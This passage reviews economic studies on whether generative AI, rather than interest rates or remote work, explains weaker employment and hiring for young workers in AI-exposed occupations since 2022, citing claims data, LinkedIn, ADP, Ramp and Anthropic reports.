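Exposed groups normally have a 20% to 80% lower risk. That advantage began to shrink in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release, and disappeared in some quarters of 2023 to 2025. Risk in the most exposed groups levelled off after the release, although a growing effect of AI should have pushed it higher.

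The shrinking advantage followed interest rates, which the Federal Reserve began raising about eight months before ChatGPT's release. Exposure seemed to have a large effect after ChatGPT when Frank and colleagues left interest rates out of their model, but that effect was no longer significant once they allowed exposed groups to respond differently to interest rates. They got similar patterns with other exposure scores, including one built from Claude use, so the result doesn't seem to come from one flawed set of scores.

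Unemployment claims mostly miss new graduates, who often can't claim benefits, so Frank and colleagues also examined 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles. They found that graduates from 2021 onward entered exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier classes. These gaps also opened before ChatGPT. Graduates whose courses covered more of the work that language models can do found jobs faster after ChatGPT, which is hard to explain if AI had made their skills worthless.

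These results are evidence against blaming AI for everything that has happened to exposed occupations since 2022. They don't rule out a smaller effect, or one on particular workers. The claims data cover only 22 broad groups. In a few states, including California and Washington, the risk for computer workers rose after the release. Employers may also have cut hiring in anticipation of AI, in which case its effect would not have started at any release date.

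The best-known evidence on the other side comes from a 2025 study of records from the payroll company ADP by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen. As Massenkoff and McCrory summarise it, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations fell by 6% to 16%, mainly because hiring slowed. Massenkoff and McCrory found a similar pattern in a federal household survey, where the rate at which people of that age started jobs in the most exposed occupations was about 14% lower than in 2022. That drop was barely statistically significant, and older workers showed no decline. They found no measurable rise in unemployment among highly exposed workers compared with unexposed workers, using a method that could detect a difference of about one percentage point.

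Remote work could instead explain the decline among young workers, since it makes training them harder. Steele and Cruz describe a study of job postings and new hires in four countries, in which Lambert and Schindler found that remote work explained falling entry-level employment better than AI did. The two effects are hard to separate because the jobs people can do from home tend to be the ones generative AI can do (the correlation was 0.7). Estimates of AI's effect can also depend on which model produced the exposure scores.

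Steele and Cruz cite a 2026 study by the financial company Ramp and Revelio Labs that looked at AI purchases by nearly 22,000 firms instead of using exposure scores. Among the firms that bought AI, the third that spent the most grew their headcount by 10.2% over two years, mostly in entry-level jobs. But those firms spent an average of only $33 a month per employee. Steele and Cruz doubt that so little spending caused so much growth, and it seems likelier that growing firms buy more software.

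The newest evidence comes from employers that use AI heavily. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found that junior positions had become a smaller share of the company's technical hiring as its use of AI agents grew. By August, agents were working six hours for every hour worked by employees. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), which shares its title with the Microsoft study, draws on interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. Interviewees described few layoffs but reduced hiring.

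These accounts link AI to hiring decisions more directly than an occupation's average exposure can, and they cover a period after the unemployment claims data end. But they come from a company that sells AI and from its customers, who are probably not typical employers. If other firms are adjusting in the same way, the change will mostly not show up in unemployment claims, because not being hired doesn't make someone eligible to claim.
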